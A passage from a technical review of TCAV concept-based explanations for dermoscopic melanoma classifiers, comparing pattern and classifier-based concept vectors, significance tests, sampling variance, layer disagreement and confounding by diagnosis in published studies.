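| Inception v3 | 1.000 | 0.976 | 0.963 | 0.954 | 0.720 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.896 | 0.548 | 0.793 | 0.888 | 0.947 |

The two values of 1.000 are weaker evidence for the shortcut than they look, because averaging is the only operation between the nearest layer and the penultimate one in ResNet-50 and Inception v3. A pattern CAV is a difference of averages, so with the same example images it must have the same product with the weights at both layers. The other columns are more informative. They support the shortcut for ResNet-50, but less well for DenseNet-121, where agreement at one layer is only 0.548. Agreement would average 0.5 if the two layers' scores were independent coin flips between 0 and 1.

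Perfect agreement would show only that the layers produce similar scores for these concepts. The penultimate layer's score would still not be a count of melanomas.

### Classifier-based CAVs and pattern CAVs

Steps 2 and 3 produce the direction that best separates the two sets of images, but TCAV needs the direction in which the activations move when the concept appears. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) show in *Navigating Neural Space* that these directions can differ considerably because of what they call distractors, which are signals in the activations unrelated to the concept.

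Suppose one activation, a1, responds to irregular streaks and to the darkness of the lesion, while another, a2, responds only to darkness. Streaks add 1 to a1, and darkness adds the same amount to both. Four example images, one pale lesion and one dark lesion in each set, could then have these activations:

| | Pale lesion | Dark lesion | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without streaks | (0, 0) | (2, 2) | (1, 1) |
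| With streaks | (1, 0) | (3, 2) | (2, 1) |

No cut-off on a1 alone can separate the sets, because its values are 0 and 2 without streaks and 1 and 3 with them. Subtracting a2 from a1 removes the effect of darkness, leaving 0 for both images without streaks and 1 for both images with them. A linear classifier that maximises the gap between the sets, such as a support vector machine, therefore has its normal along (1, −1). But adding streaks to a lesion moves its activations along (1, 0), 45 degrees from that normal. The classifier gives a2 a negative weight because subtracting it cancels darkness, even though a2 doesn't respond to streaks.

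This tilt can reverse a TCAV result. If the melanoma logit is a1 + 2·a2, adding streaks raises it by 1. The sensitivity along (1, 0) is also 1, and the TCAV score is 1. Along the classifier's normal, the sensitivity is 1 − 2 = −1 and the score is 0, which wrongly suggests that streaks lower the melanoma logit, even though the classifier sorts all four example images correctly.

A pattern CAV avoids the tilt by reversing the regression. A classifier predicts the label from all the activations together, whereas the pattern CAV comes from predicting each activation separately from the label. If t is 1 for concept images and 0 for negative images, the entry of the pattern CAV for activation j is

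v_j = cov(a_j, t) / var(t),

the covariance of the activation and the label divided by the variance of the label. This is the slope of the regression line for that activation.

With two labels, the formula reduces to the average of the concept set minus the average of the negative set. If q is the share of concept images, the covariance is q(1 − q) times this difference and the variance of t is q(1 − q), so the factor cancels when one is divided by the other. In the example, the difference is (2, 1) − (1, 1) = (1, 0), the correct direction.

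FastCAV subtracts the average activation of all the images, instead of the negative set's average, from the average of the concept images. If q is the fraction of images that are concept images, the resulting vector is 1 − q times as long as the difference between the concept and negative averages. It points the same way, so it gives the same TCAV score.

The two kinds of CAV also respond differently to the scale of the activations. Multiplying one activation by 10 and dividing the weights that use it by 10 leaves every prediction unchanged, but shrinks the gradient's entry for that activation tenfold. The pattern CAV's entry grows tenfold, so the sensitivity stays the same. With an unpenalised logistic regression, the CAV's entry shrinks tenfold along with the gradient's, so the activation's contribution to the sensitivity falls to a hundredth of its former size. Standardising the activations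 before fitting the classifier reduces this problem, but Pahde and colleagues note that analysts often skip this step.

Pahde and colleagues compared the two methods on real networks by pasting a timestamp into some melanoma images in ISIC 2019. They measured how the timestamp changed an image's activations by comparing the image with and without it. At all 13 convolutional layers of a VGG16 network, the pattern CAV was closer to the direction of this change than the normal of a support vector machine was. The support vector machine was better at separating the images, as expected. Pahde and colleagues recommend classifier-based CAVs for tasks such as detecting a concept in an image.

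They also ran TCAV on computer-generated birds. Each of the ten classes had one defining part, such as a particular wing or beak, and the other parts were random, so a network had to use the defining part to classify the birds correctly. They measured how far each TCAV score was from 0.5. Pattern CAVs reached the maximum distance of 0.5 with VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, but classifier-based CAVs did not. Every method reached the maximum with ResNet-18.

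The bird experiment is less convincing than the timestamp experiment. A score of 0 would mean that the defining part lowers the logit of its own class, but it is as far from 0.5 as a score of 1, so a wrong sign can count as a perfect result. The ResNet-18 result may also be due to the affine head. If the activations came from the end of the network's last block, every direction would have scored 0 or 1.

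### What a difference of averages takes in

The pattern CAV cancels a distractor only if the distractor is equally common in images with and without the concept. Pahde and colleagues prove that noise drops out when it is independent of the concept label. This condition can be met when the concept is a pasted timestamp, but it usually fails for a dermoscopic criterion because lesions with and without the criterion also differ in diagnosis and in other criteria.

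If the lesions with streaks in the example were darker by 0.5 on average, their average activations would be (2.5, 1.5), and the pattern CAV would be (1.5, 0.5) instead of (1, 0). A network whose melanoma logit is a2 responds to darkness but not to streaks, yet its sensitivity to the "streak" vector would be 0.5 for every image, and its TCAV score would be 1. The support vector machine would still give (1, −1), because subtracting a2 would still separate the sets perfectly. With that vector, the network's TCAV score would be 0, wrongly suggesting that streaks lower the logit.

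Neither method gives the right answer in this example. In Derm7pt, diagnosis can be a confounder just as darkness is here, so pattern CAVs depend heavily on sets that are balanced for diagnosis and, as far as possible, for the other criteria. Using a classifier-based CAV doesn't avoid the problem, because the classifier will use the diagnosis whenever that helps it separate the sets.

An analyst can get both vectors from the same activations with almost no extra computation. If the vectors give different scores, the result depends on how the method handles other signals in the images, and the analyst should look for those signals before interpreting either score.

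### What the score leaves out

A TCAV score discards the size of each sensitivity. If the image at (1, 3) in the first example had activations (1, 30), its sensitivity would be 30 instead of 3. The mean sensitivity of the five images would rise from 0.6 to 6, but the TCAV score would stay at 0.6. Kim and colleagues mention that one could use a measure that accounts for size.

The omission can make an irrelevant concept look important. Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021), in *Best of both worlds*, trained a small network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones. The bars were red or green, and their colour was unrelated to their orientation. The network classified every test image correctly, so it did not need colour. Its sensitivities to colour were smaller than those to orientation, but colour still passed TCAV's significance test at two of the three layers.

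The simplest remedy is to use the sensitivities themselves instead of counting their signs. *CEBaB* (2022), a benchmark for explanations of language models, does this. But a sensitivity has no natural unit. It doubles if the CAV is twice as long, and it also depends on how widely a network's logits spread, so the analyst has to put networks on a common scale before comparing them.

It makes sense to leave a pattern CAV at its original length, because one step along it then equals the average difference between the negative set and the concept set. The sensitivity estimates how much the logit would change over that difference. In the streak example the estimate is 1, which is the amount that streaks add to the logit.

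This estimate assumes that the logit keeps changing at the same rate, which a non-linear network does not guarantee. *Robust Semantic Interpretability* (2021) therefore moves the activations a fixed distance along the CAV and reruns the rest of the network. In the first worked example, a full step along (1, −1) changes the five logits by 0, 0, −2, 2 and −2. Only one logit rises, although three of the sensitivities are positive. The analyst has to choose the length of the step, and a long step may produce activations that no real image would.

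Schrouff and colleagues' own method, integrated conceptual sensitivity, adds up the effect along a path from a baseline to the image's activations. One choice of baseline is a − λv, the activations with an amount λ of the concept direction taken away. The method then reduces to a simple difference in the network's output,

h(a) − h(a − λv).

Another baseline is a point where the network gives melanoma a probability of 0.5. For a binary classifier with an affine head, the result is then

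cos²(v, w) × (p − 0.5),

where cos(v, w) is the cosine of the angle between the CAV and the weights, and p is the image's probability of melanoma. For the weights (3, 1), the directions (0.4, −1) and (0.3, −1) have squared cosines of about 0.003 and 0.001. The method therefore gives both a value close to zero, where TCAV gave 1 and 0. But squaring the cosine removes its sign, so a CAV and its exact opposite get the same value. With this baseline, the method can show that a direction matters little, but it cannot show whether the concept raises or lowers the melanoma score.

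In the experiment with coloured bars, integrated conceptual sensitivity assigned values close to zero to colour. With fewer example images, it distinguished less clearly between a network that needed a concept and one that did not. Schrouff and colleagues found that this contrast fell from 45% to 15% when they cut the number of example images from 30 per activation to 0.1. Derm7pt has 251 images with irregular streaks, or about 0.12 per activation in a layer with 2,048 activations.

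Standard TCAV counts an image as 1 if its sensitivity s is positive and 0 otherwise, so a tiny change in s around zero can flip the image's whole contribution. *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) replaces this jump with Φ(αs), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, a smooth curve that rises from 0 to 1 and passes through 0.5 at s = 0. The constant α sets how steep the curve is. A very large α brings back the ordinary TCAV score, while an α near zero gives every image about 0.5.

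To score a whole class, Schnoor and colleagues recommend dividing each image's sensitivity s by τ, the standard deviation it would have across CAVs fitted to different draws of example images, and then averaging Φ(s/τ) over the images. Under their statistical model, Φ(s/τ) is the probability that an image's true sensitivity is positive.

This version measures confidence in the sign of the effect rather than its size. A sensitivity of 0.1 with a τ of 0.2 contributes Φ(0.5), or 0.69. With 36 times as many example images, τ would fall to about 0.03 and the same sensitivity would contribute 0.999. A weak effect can therefore bring the score close to 1 if the analyst has enough images to measure it precisely.

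## How far the scores depend on the examples drawn

Any two sets of images produce a CAV. Even if an analyst splits dermoscopic images at random, a linear classifier finds a direction from one half to the other, and the melanoma logit rises or falls along it. Kim and colleagues pointed this out when they introduced TCAV, and they proposed a significance test to screen out such directions.

### The test against chance

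In the original version of the method, the analyst repeats the procedure, typically 500 times, with a new batch of random negative images each time. The analyst then uses a two-sided t-test to check whether the mean score differs from 0.5, the value expected when a direction has no consistent effect.

Later studies often compare a concept's scores with those of random CAVs, which are fitted to meaningless labels in the same network and layer. Nicolson and colleagues fitted 30 CAVs per concept, using the same concept images each time but different negatives. They made random CAVs by contrasting pairs of random sets, and compared the two groups of scores with Welch's t-test, which allows the groups to have different variances. Lucieri and colleagues fitted 20 CAVs per concept on resampled splits of the same images, and 50 random CAVs. Each random CAV was fitted to 1,000 randomly labelled images,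 drawn from 2,870 that showed neither melanomas nor naevi.

An analyst who tests many concepts also has to correct for the number of tests. Testing eight concepts at five layers makes 40 tests, and at a threshold of 0.05 about two would pass by chance if the network responded to none of the concepts. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.00125.

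### What a significant score rules out

The null hypothesis is that the concept labels make no difference to the mean score. Rejecting it means that the labels are associated with something in the images that affects the logit, which could still be the diagnosis or another criterion. Random labels put about the same share of melanomas in both sets, so the melanoma direction D largely cancels out of a random CAV. The unbalanced streak CAV contains 0.48D, so it would easily outscore the random CAVs even in a melanoma classifier that ignores streaks.

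Nicolson and colleagues produced an error of this kind with computer-drawn shapes. They trained one network on images in which colour, shape and texture were independent, and another on images in which only triangles could be red. They then tested the class "striped triangles". In the first network, only stripes and triangles had high scores at several layers. In the second, red did too. But the second network recognised all 2,374 test images with striped triangles, whatever their colour, so it probably didn't need red. The CAVs for "red" and "triangle" had become similar because the two occurred together.

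An analyst can test against a stricter null hypothesis by shuffling the streak labels separately among melanomas and among other lesions. Each shuffled "streak" set then has 153 melanomas and 98 other lesions, as the real one does, so its CAV also contains about 0.48D. If the real CAV gives no larger sensitivities than the shuffled ones, the diagnosis is enough to explain the result. The comparison has to use sensitivities because the TCAV scores could all be 1. Shuffling within groups that also share a type of pigment network would control for that criterion too, but the groups would be smaller.

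### More runs, smaller p-values

The p-value of the usual test depends on how many runs the analyst makes. Suppose the layer has an affine head, so each run scores 0 or 1. With the numbers of runs that Lucieri and colleagues used, 13 of 20 streak CAVs might score 1, against 25 of 50 random CAVs. The means are 0.65 and 0.50, and

t = (0.65 − 0.50) / √(0.0120 + 0.0051) ≈ 1.15.

The numbers under the square root are the squared standard errors of the two means. The p-value is about 0.26, so the result is not significant. With ten times as many runs and the same rates (130 of 200 against 250 of 500), t is about 3.7 and the p-value is below 0.001, although the analyst has collected no new images and learned nothing new about the network.

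The t-test assumes that the runs are independent, which would be reasonable if each run used new images. Runs that draw from the same pool of images share the pool's errors. If each run computes a pattern CAV from a random half of the concept images and a random half of the negatives, the sensitivity has two errors with the same standard deviation. One changes from run to run, and the other comes from the pool and is the same in every run.

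For a concept with no real effect, a pool error of only 0.39 standard deviations makes 65% of the runs score 1. About 70% of pools have an error at least that large in either direction. Adding runs makes the estimate of the pool's error more precise, so with enough runs nearly every irrelevant concept would test as significant.

*Robust Semantic Interpretability* (2021) reports false positives on that scale. Its experiments used concepts that should not matter to a class, such as colour for aprons and texture for great white sharks, and TCAV's t-test found them significant at every layer tested. The network may have used these concepts after all, but a test that finds every concept significant is of little use for screening them. The paper attributes the result to the t-test underestimating the variance of scores under the null hypothesis.

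The proposed replacement is a permutation test. It shuffles the labels on the concept images, fits a CAV to each shuffled set, and counts how often the shuffled score is at least as far from 0.5 as the real one. More shuffles make this p-value more precise without pushing it towards zero. For texture and sharks, the permutation test reduced TCAV's false positives from 100% to 60% before correction for multiple tests. Combined with a score based on a full step along the CAV, it reduced them to 13%, and to none after the correction. At a layer with an affine head, every shuffled CAV also scores 0 or 1, so the analyst would have to compare sensitivities instead.

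### The spread measured on melanoma classifiers

In 2026, Aslam and colleagues fitted 30 CAVs to each of their 70-image Derm7pt concept sets to measure how much the scores vary for their ISIC 2019 melanoma classifiers. The table gives the average standard deviation of the TCAV scores and the average p-value for support vector machines (SVMs) and for pattern CAVs.

| Network | Standard deviation, SVM | Standard deviation, pattern CAV | Mean p-value, SVM | Mean p-value, pattern CAV |
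|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.268 | 0.111 | 0.056 | 0.029 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.314 | 0.229 | 0.170 | 0.081 |
| Inception v3 | 0.251 | 0.123 | 0.115 | 0.025 |

Scores range from 0 to 1, so their standard deviation cannot exceed about 0.5, and the standard deviations for SVMs are large on that scale. If every run scored 0 or 1, a standard deviation of 0.314 would mean that about one run in nine gave the opposite result from the rest. A single run with an SVM therefore cannot show whether one criterion matters more than another.

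Aslam and colleagues attribute the difference to the fact that an SVM's boundary depends on the few images closest to it, which can change whenever the negatives change, whereas a pattern CAV depends on the average of all the images, which changes less. On a synthetic set of geometric shapes, however, the scores of pattern CAVs varied slightly more than those of SVMs in two of the three image networks.

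The average p-values are harder to interpret, because an average of 0.029 can combine many concepts with values near zero and a few that are clearly not significant. The p-values also depend on the choice of 30 runs. The standard deviations cover only what changed between runs, which Aslam and colleagues describe as the negative images drawn and how the classifier's fit converged. A different set of 70 images of irregular streaks could change the scores further.

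### What more images can and cannot steady

*On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, a theoretical analysis from 2025, explains part of this spread. It treats the concept images as fixed and proves that the variances of a CAV and of each image's sensitivity fall in proportion to 1/N as the number of random negatives N grows. Experiments on images, tables and text, with 10 to 300 negatives per CAV, agreed with this result.

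Concept images are the scarce ones in dermoscopy, however, and the rule doesn't cover their share of the error. For a pattern CAV fitted to n concept images and N negatives with equal spread σ, the variance of a sensitivity is

σ²/n + σ²/N.

Starting from 70 images in each set, increasing the negatives to 700 reduces the standard deviation by 26%. Even an unlimited number of negatives would reduce it by only 29%, because the variation from drawing only 70 concept images would remain.

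The TCAV score can stay unstable even when the CAV becomes steady. In most of the experiments, the variance of the score hardly fell as N grew. The proposed reason is that some images have a sensitivity close to zero, so a tiny change in the CAV can flip its sign. These flips don't average out across images because they all depend on the same CAV, and with an affine head every image flips at once.

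The recommendation from the analysis is to divide the negatives among many runs and average the scores, which reduces the variance in proportion to the number of independent runs. Schnoor and colleagues object that each run then has a noisier CAV, which pulls the average score towards 0.5.

Their formulas show how the two effects trade off for one image. Suppose the image's true sensitivity is positive and equals one standard error of a CAV fitted to all the example images. That CAV gives a positive sensitivity with probability 0.84. If the analyst instead divides the images among four CAVs, the standard error of each doubles, and the probability that each gives a positive sensitivity falls to 0.69.

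| | Expected score | Standard deviation | Mean squared error from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One CAV from all the images | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.159 |
| Average of four CAVs | 0.69 | 0.23 | 0.149 |

Splitting the images across several runs and averaging the scores makes the result much more repeatable but hardly more accurate. Schnoor and colleagues recommend fitting one CAV to all the images and using their smooth score, which can match the expected value of the averaged score with about a third less variance. For ordinary TCAV scores, averaging is still better than using a single run, as long as the analyst reports both the number of runs and the number of images in each.

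### Lower variance is not lower bias

Confounded example sets can make the scores more stable. If a classifier ignores streaks and has sensitivity d to the melanoma direction, its expected sensitivity to the unbalanced streak CAV is 0.48d. If the error between draws has a standard deviation of 0.24d, the sensitivity is positive in about 98% of draws. Balancing the sets for diagnosis, with the same error, reduces this to half. At an affine head, balancing would raise the standard deviation of the scores from 0.15 to 0.50, and the unstable scores would be the correct result. An analyst who chooses example sets or methods by how repeatable the scores are may therefore choose the confounded ones.

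The same caution applies to pattern CAVs. Aslam and colleagues measured a smaller spread for them, so new draws change the result less, but the direction could still represent the diagnosis rather than the criterion.

Nicolson and colleagues encountered this problem with their own melanoma classifier, a ResNet-50 trained on ISIC 2019. They used 70 Derm7pt images per concept and drew the negative examples 30 times. The scores looked convincing because many were consistent across layers, and the atypical and irregular forms of the criteria scored high for melanoma, as a dermatologist would expect.

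The CAVs behind these scores were poor classifiers. With random negatives, they classified only 50 to 65% of held-out images correctly, where guessing would give 50%. Using images without the criterion as negatives raised accuracy to between 60 and 75%. A direction that contained only the diagnosis could do about as well, since the earlier calculation for irregular streaks gave 74% for such a direction.

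Opposite concepts also had similar CAVs when the negatives lacked the criterion altogether. For example, the CAV for regular vessels had a cosine similarity of 0.11 with the CAV for irregular vessels, and of zero or less with the CAVs for all other concepts. Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither choice of negatives gave meaningful TCAV scores for the medical concepts.

The similarity between the two CAVs is weaker evidence for that conclusion than the low accuracy, because it comes partly from their shared negatives. If the average activations for regular vessels, irregular vessels and no vessels were equally far apart, they would form an equilateral triangle. Both CAVs would start at the "no vessels" corner, 60 degrees apart, so their cosine similarity would be 0.5, and each could still represent its concept well. To find out whether a network separates regular from irregular vessels,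 the analyst should contrast those two sets directly.

### Disagreement between layers

Scores can also change with the layer. For the melanoma classifiers of Aslam and colleagues, pattern CAVs usually agreed better with the penultimate layer than SVMs did. Averaged over the five layers they tested, agreement was 0.96 against 0.73 in ResNet-50 and 0.92 against 0.74 in Inception v3. DenseNet-121 was the exception, with 0.81 for pattern CAVs and 0.84 for SVMs, because pattern CAVs agreed less at two of its layers:

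| DenseNet-121 layer, counted back from the penultimate layer | Pattern CAV | SVM |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest | 0.896 | 0.870 |
| Second | 0.548 | 0.831 |
| Third | 0.793 | 0.818 |
| Fourth | 0.888 | 0.846 |
| Fifth | 0.947 | 0.848 |

SVMs also gave better agreement at most layers of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. Aslam and colleagues recommend SVMs for more complex problems, where they suggest a difference of averages may give a worse concept direction.

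Scores for a concept can differ between layers even without sampling error. Nicolson and colleagues proved that two CAVs at different layers can have the same effect on every image only if the part of the network between the layers computes a linear function, or a linear function plus one that repeats at regular intervals along the first CAV. Real networks are unlikely to do this, so CAVs for the same concept at two layers test somewhat different things.

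One score for agreement between layers is 1 when all layers put a concept on the same side of the random CAVs and 0 when they are evenly split. With five layers, a four-to-one split scores 0.6 and a three-to-two split scores 0.2. The average for an ImageNet classifier was 0.87, but 14% of the combinations of concept and class scored 0.5 or less.

In one of their networks for drawn shapes, the concept "cross" raised the logit of a class at one layer and lowered it at the next. Linear classifiers detected shapes with more than 93% accuracy at both layers, so accuracy could not be used to decide which layer's result to trust. Reporting only one layer would have hidden the disagreement.

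### Another collection of examples

Repeatedly redrawing images from Derm7pt cannot show how much the scores would change with images from elsewhere. *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* tests the effect of changing datasets by comparing CAVs learned from two sets of everyday photographs, ADE20k and Pascal. The average cosine between paired CAVs was only about 0.08, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. It was 0.27 for "ceiling" and slightly negative for "rock".

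The CAVs from both collections detected their concepts well, so poor detection does not explain the low cosines. The area under the ROC curve, which is 50% for guessing and 100% for perfect ranking, averaged 92% for CAVs from ADE20k and 88% for those from Pascal. Two linear classifiers can detect the same concept using different activations, so similar accuracy does not imply similar directions. The collections also differed in content. For example, dogs appeared in 12% of Pascal images and 0.5% of ADE20k images.

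The recommendation was to use example images that resemble the classifier's training data, but in dermoscopy, analysts often have to test classifiers trained on ISIC images with concepts from the Derm7pt atlas. They can partly check the scores by repeating the test with PH2 images for the criteria that both Derm7pt and PH2 label. If the scores disagree, the cause may be differences between the two collections or the small number of PH2 examples. The spread of scores over draws within each collection helps to tell these apart.

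### What to report with a score

A reader can judge a TCAV score for a dermoscopic criterion only if the analyst reports several other figures with it.

1. The size and make-up of both sets. This includes the number of melanomas in each and how often the other criteria occur, as well as the source of the images.
2. The CAV's accuracy on held-out images. It should stand beside the accuracy that the diagnosis alone would give on the same sets. All images of one lesion should be on the same side of the split.
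3. The spread over draws at every layer tested. The analyst should redraw the concept images as well as the negatives, and state how many images each run used and how far the runs overlap. The range of scores is more informative than a p-value that shrinks with the number of runs. If retrained copies of the classifier are available, their spread belongs here too.
4. The result for a diagnosis CAV, fitted to melanomas and other lesions from the same collection.

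The diagnosis CAV shows how much of the streak result the diagnosis could explain. In Derm7pt, irregular streaks appear in 61% of melanomas and 13% of other lesions, so in the simplified model the diagnosis CAV equals D + 0.48S, where S is the part that streaks add. The streak CAV equals S + 0.48D. Solving the two equations for S gives

S = (streak CAV − 0.48 × diagnosis CAV) / 0.77.

Both CAVs must be pattern CAVs at their original length. The table applies the formula to two hypothetical classifiers. One responds only to D and the other only to S, each with a sensitivity of 1.

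| | Responds only to D | Responds only to S |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity to the streak CAV | 0.48 | 1 |
| Sensitivity to the diagnosis CAV | 1 | 0.48 |
| TCAV score for either CAV | 1 | 1 |
| Sensitivity to S after the correction | 0 | 1 |

These classifiers can be distinguished by their corrected sensitivities but not by their TCAV scores. The corrected direction still reflects other criteria that occur with streaks, such as an atypical pigment network. Regressing each activation on the diagnosis and all seven criteria at once would account for those too, but the estimates would vary more between draws.

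## What the tests have found for dermoscopic criteria

Two studies report TCAV scores for most checklist criteria. Lucieri and colleagues tested one network in 2020, and a group from Ilmenau and Jena tested 48 networks in 2025. Neither study includes a diagnosis CAV, so readers have to use other figures to work out how much of the results the diagnosis could explain.

### One network from the 2017 challenge

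Lucieri and colleagues wanted to explain a classifier that already performed well, so they took one from an entry to the 2017 challenge of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) instead of training their own. Classifiers in the challenge had to tell melanomas, naevi and seborrhoeic keratoses apart. The entry, from the RECOD laboratory at the University of Campinas in Brazil, combined seven networks and ranked first for melanoma, with an area under the ROC curve of 87.4%. Lucieri and colleagues tested only one of the seven, an Inception v4 that RECOD had trained on 9,640 images, so the 87.4% does not measure that network's performance.

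Lucieri and colleagues fitted 20 CAVs per concept at the layer mixed_6h. For each diagnosis, they computed TCAV scores from that diagnosis's logit and images, using the challenge's own data, whose test set has 393 naevi, 117 melanomas and 90 seborrhoeic keratoses. They compared each concept's scores with those of 50 random CAVs using a two-sided t-test at the 0.05 level. They fitted the random CAVs to images that showed neither melanomas nor naevi, because they wanted images that would rarely show the criteria.

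On Derm7pt, every concept classifier was significantly more accurate than the random classifiers. The TCAV scores appear only in bar charts, so the table gives the direction in which each concept moves a logit instead of exact scores. A logit "rises" if the mean TCAV score is above 0.5.

| Concept, from Derm7pt | Naevus logit | Melanoma logit | Seborrhoeic keratosis logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical pigment network, regular streaks, regular dots and globules | Rises | Falls | Falls |
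| Atypical pigment network, irregular streaks, irregular dots and globules, blue-white veil, regression structures | Falls | Rises | Rises |
| Streaks of either kind, dots and globules of either kind | Falls | Rises | Rises |
| Pigment network of either kind | No clear direction | No clear direction | Falls |

The result for regular streaks is less certain than it appears in the table. Lucieri and colleagues list them among the concepts that raise the naevus logit, but also write that streaks of either kind have a "stronger negative influence" than regular ones, which suggests that both lower it.

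In one experiment, the score for pigment network was not significant. This is unsurprising because the concept set combines typical and atypical networks, which move the logits in opposite directions.

The results with PH2 images look similar but come from weaker CAVs. Many of the concept classifiers were barely better than the random ones, and Lucieri and colleagues dropped every concept whose classifier got less than 55% of the validation images right. This cut-off is low for such small sets. For regression structures, the set has PH2's 25 examples and 25 other images. If the classifier does no better than chance, its accuracy has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, even if every image is used for validation once. A concept that the layer does not represent would then pass about a quarter of the time. Repeating the split 20 times doesn't help much because it reuses the same 50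 images.

Among the PH2 concepts that passed, only typical network, regular dots and globules, and symmetry raised the naevus logit. The melanoma scores showed the opposite pattern, with high scores for asymmetry about two axes and for three or more colours. For seborrhoeic keratosis, typical network scored low and all the other concepts scored high.

Some of these results duplicate each other. Every PH2 image has either a typical or an atypical network, so the images of one concept are the negatives for the other. Apart from sampling differences, the two CAVs therefore point in opposite directions, and if moving along one raises the naevus logit, moving along the other almost certainly lowers it.

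### Does the network use the criteria "in the correct way"?

Lucieri and colleagues conclude that the network uses the dermoscopic criteria. Their table of directions is consistent with that conclusion, but a network that ignores the criteria and recognises melanomas by other means could produce the same table.

The naevus and melanoma scores mirror each other, which is close to automatic. The probabilities depend only on the differences between the logits. With the usual training loss, each training image pushes the correct logit up and the others down by amounts that cancel. Training therefore has little effect on the sum of the three logits, and for any direction in the activations the sensitivities add up to roughly zero:

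s(naevus) + s(melanoma) + s(keratosis) ≈ 0.

If a direction has a sensitivity of 0.3 for the melanoma logit and 0.2 for the keratosis logit, its sensitivity for the naevus logit is about −0.5. The naevus scores therefore largely follow from the other two and provide little independent confirmation.

The directions for melanoma could come from the mix of diagnoses in the concept sets. Among the melanomas and naevi in Derm7pt, most images with irregular streaks are melanomas, while most with regular dots and globules are naevi. Only about 32 melanomas lack irregular dots and globules, so at most 11% of the 300 images with regular ones can be melanomas, compared with at least 42% of the other images. Even when regular and irregular streaks are combined, at least 46% of the images with streaks are melanomas, compared with at most 20% of those without.

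A CAV that encoded only the diagnosis would therefore raise the melanoma logit for irregular streaks and for streaks of either kind, and lower it for regular dots and globules. Lucieri and colleagues found the same directions of effect. Their random baseline cannot show whether a CAV encodes only the diagnosis, because random labels do not separate melanomas from naevi.

Lucieri and colleagues also ranked test images by their position along a CAV and displayed the first and last five for typical network, irregular streaks and regression structures. They judged that the concept was clearly visible in the first five and virtually absent from the last five. A CAV for the diagnosis, rather than the criterion, could produce a similar display. If irregular streaks are as common in the test images as in Derm7pt, five randomly chosen melanomas would include three with streaks on average, and five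 naevi would include fewer than one. A better check would be to rank only the melanomas and ask a dermatologist to mark streaks without seeing the ranking.

The scores for seborrhoeic keratosis are more informative because the concept sets contained no keratoses. Atypical network, irregular streaks and blue-white veil raised the keratosis logit as well as the melanoma logit. This suggests that the CAVs point away from naevi rather than specifically towards melanoma.

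Lucieri and colleagues offer another possible explanation, though they proposed it after seeing the scores. Keratoses can have dots, blue-grey areas and structures that resemble a pigment network, and the classifier may represent those structures as an atypical pigment network. An analyst could learn more by computing the sensitivity of the difference between the two logits, melanoma minus keratosis. A positive value would mean that the concept direction favours melanoma over keratosis, which the separate TCAV scores cannot show.

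### Forty-eight networks and one summary score

*Generalizability of Concept Knowledge in Machine Learning Using TCAV Scores* (Schwinghammer, Schmalwasser and colleagues, 2025) used many more networks to test whether the scores generalize to images from another source, a change known as a domain shift. Classifiers often become less accurate when the camera or its settings change, and explanations of them might too.

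They used three collections of dermoscopic images, BCN20000, HAM10000 and MSK, and kept only melanomas and naevi. Melanomas make up 41% of the selected images from BCN20000, 31% of those from MSK and 10% of those from HAM10000. They trained 16 networks on each collection, using four architectures: VGG16, VGG19, Inception v3 and ResNet-50. They then computed TCAV scores for each network with target images from the collection it was trained on and from the other two.

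The concept images always came from Derm7pt. The eight concepts were the benign and suspicious forms of pigment network, streaks, and dots and globules, plus blue-white veil and regression structures. Schwinghammer and colleagues followed the 2020 procedure closely, using logistic regression to fit 20 CAVs per concept. For the baseline, they fitted 160 random CAVs to randomly labeled images from another ISIC collection.

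The concept classifiers had a mean F1 score of 0.705 on held-out Derm7pt images. F1 combines precision, the share of "yes" answers that are correct, with recall, the share of concept images that the classifier finds. Schwinghammer and colleagues compare the mean with a baseline of 0.5, because classifiers trained on random labels scored 0.51. Only 25 of the 7,680 concept classifiers scored below 0.5.

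This baseline is too easy to beat if the test images are balanced. A classifier that labels every image positive then has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.67. For irregular streaks, a classifier that recognised every melanoma but had no information about streaks would reach about 0.71 on balanced images. The same classifier would reach only 0.63 on the unbalanced set of melanomas and naevi. Schwinghammer and colleagues say in one place that they balanced the test images and in another that they left them unchanged, so it is hard to judge how good 0.705 is.

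Of the TCAV results, 78.1% differed significantly from the random baseline. This is far more than the 5% expected by chance, but it includes any significant results in the unexpected direction. The baseline also has the same weakness as the one used in 2020.

Eight concepts, 48 networks, two diagnoses and three targets give 2,304 combinations. To summarise them, Schwinghammer and colleagues introduced the concept detection score. They first divided the concepts into two groups by the diagnosis that each suggests:

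- naevus criteria: typical network, regular streaks, and regular dots and globules
- melanoma criteria: atypical network, irregular streaks, irregular dots and globules, blue-white veil and regression structures

The concept detection score is the average of the TCAV scores T over all the criteria in a group and all 20 runs, with T replaced by 1 − T when the criteria suggest a different diagnosis from the logit's. For example, the score for naevus criteria averages T for the naevus logit and 1 − T for the melanoma logit. Each network has four concept detection scores per target, one for each combination of criteria group and logit. A score of 1 means that every criterion moved the logit in the expected direction for every image.

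Suppose the three naevus criteria have mean TCAV scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 for melanoma. Subtracting each from 1 gives 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and the concept detection score is their average, 0.7. The average does not show that the third criterion had the unexpected direction.

The name is misleading, because the score measures agreement with the checklist rather than detection. If a network represented regular streaks perfectly but treated them as a sign of melanoma, streaks would pull the score towards 0. If it represented them perfectly but didn't use them, they would contribute about 0.5, the same as a concept the network could not detect.

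Schwinghammer and colleagues show the individual TCAV scores for one network, trained and tested on BCN20000, which they selected for its good concept detection. For naevi, the naevus criteria mostly scored near 1 and the melanoma criteria near 0. For melanomas, the direction reversed for most criteria. This resembles the result for the RECOD network, but we can't tell how common the pattern is from one network selected this way.

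### Scores that hardly depend on the images tested

Changing the target images made little difference to the concept detection scores. For networks trained on the same collection, the median scores differed between targets by 0.022 on average and by 0.054 at most. Each cell of the table gives the median difference between a network's highest and lowest scores across the three targets, with the largest difference for any network in brackets.

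| Training images | Naevus criteria, naevi | Naevus criteria, melanomas | Melanoma criteria, naevi | Melanoma criteria, melanomas |
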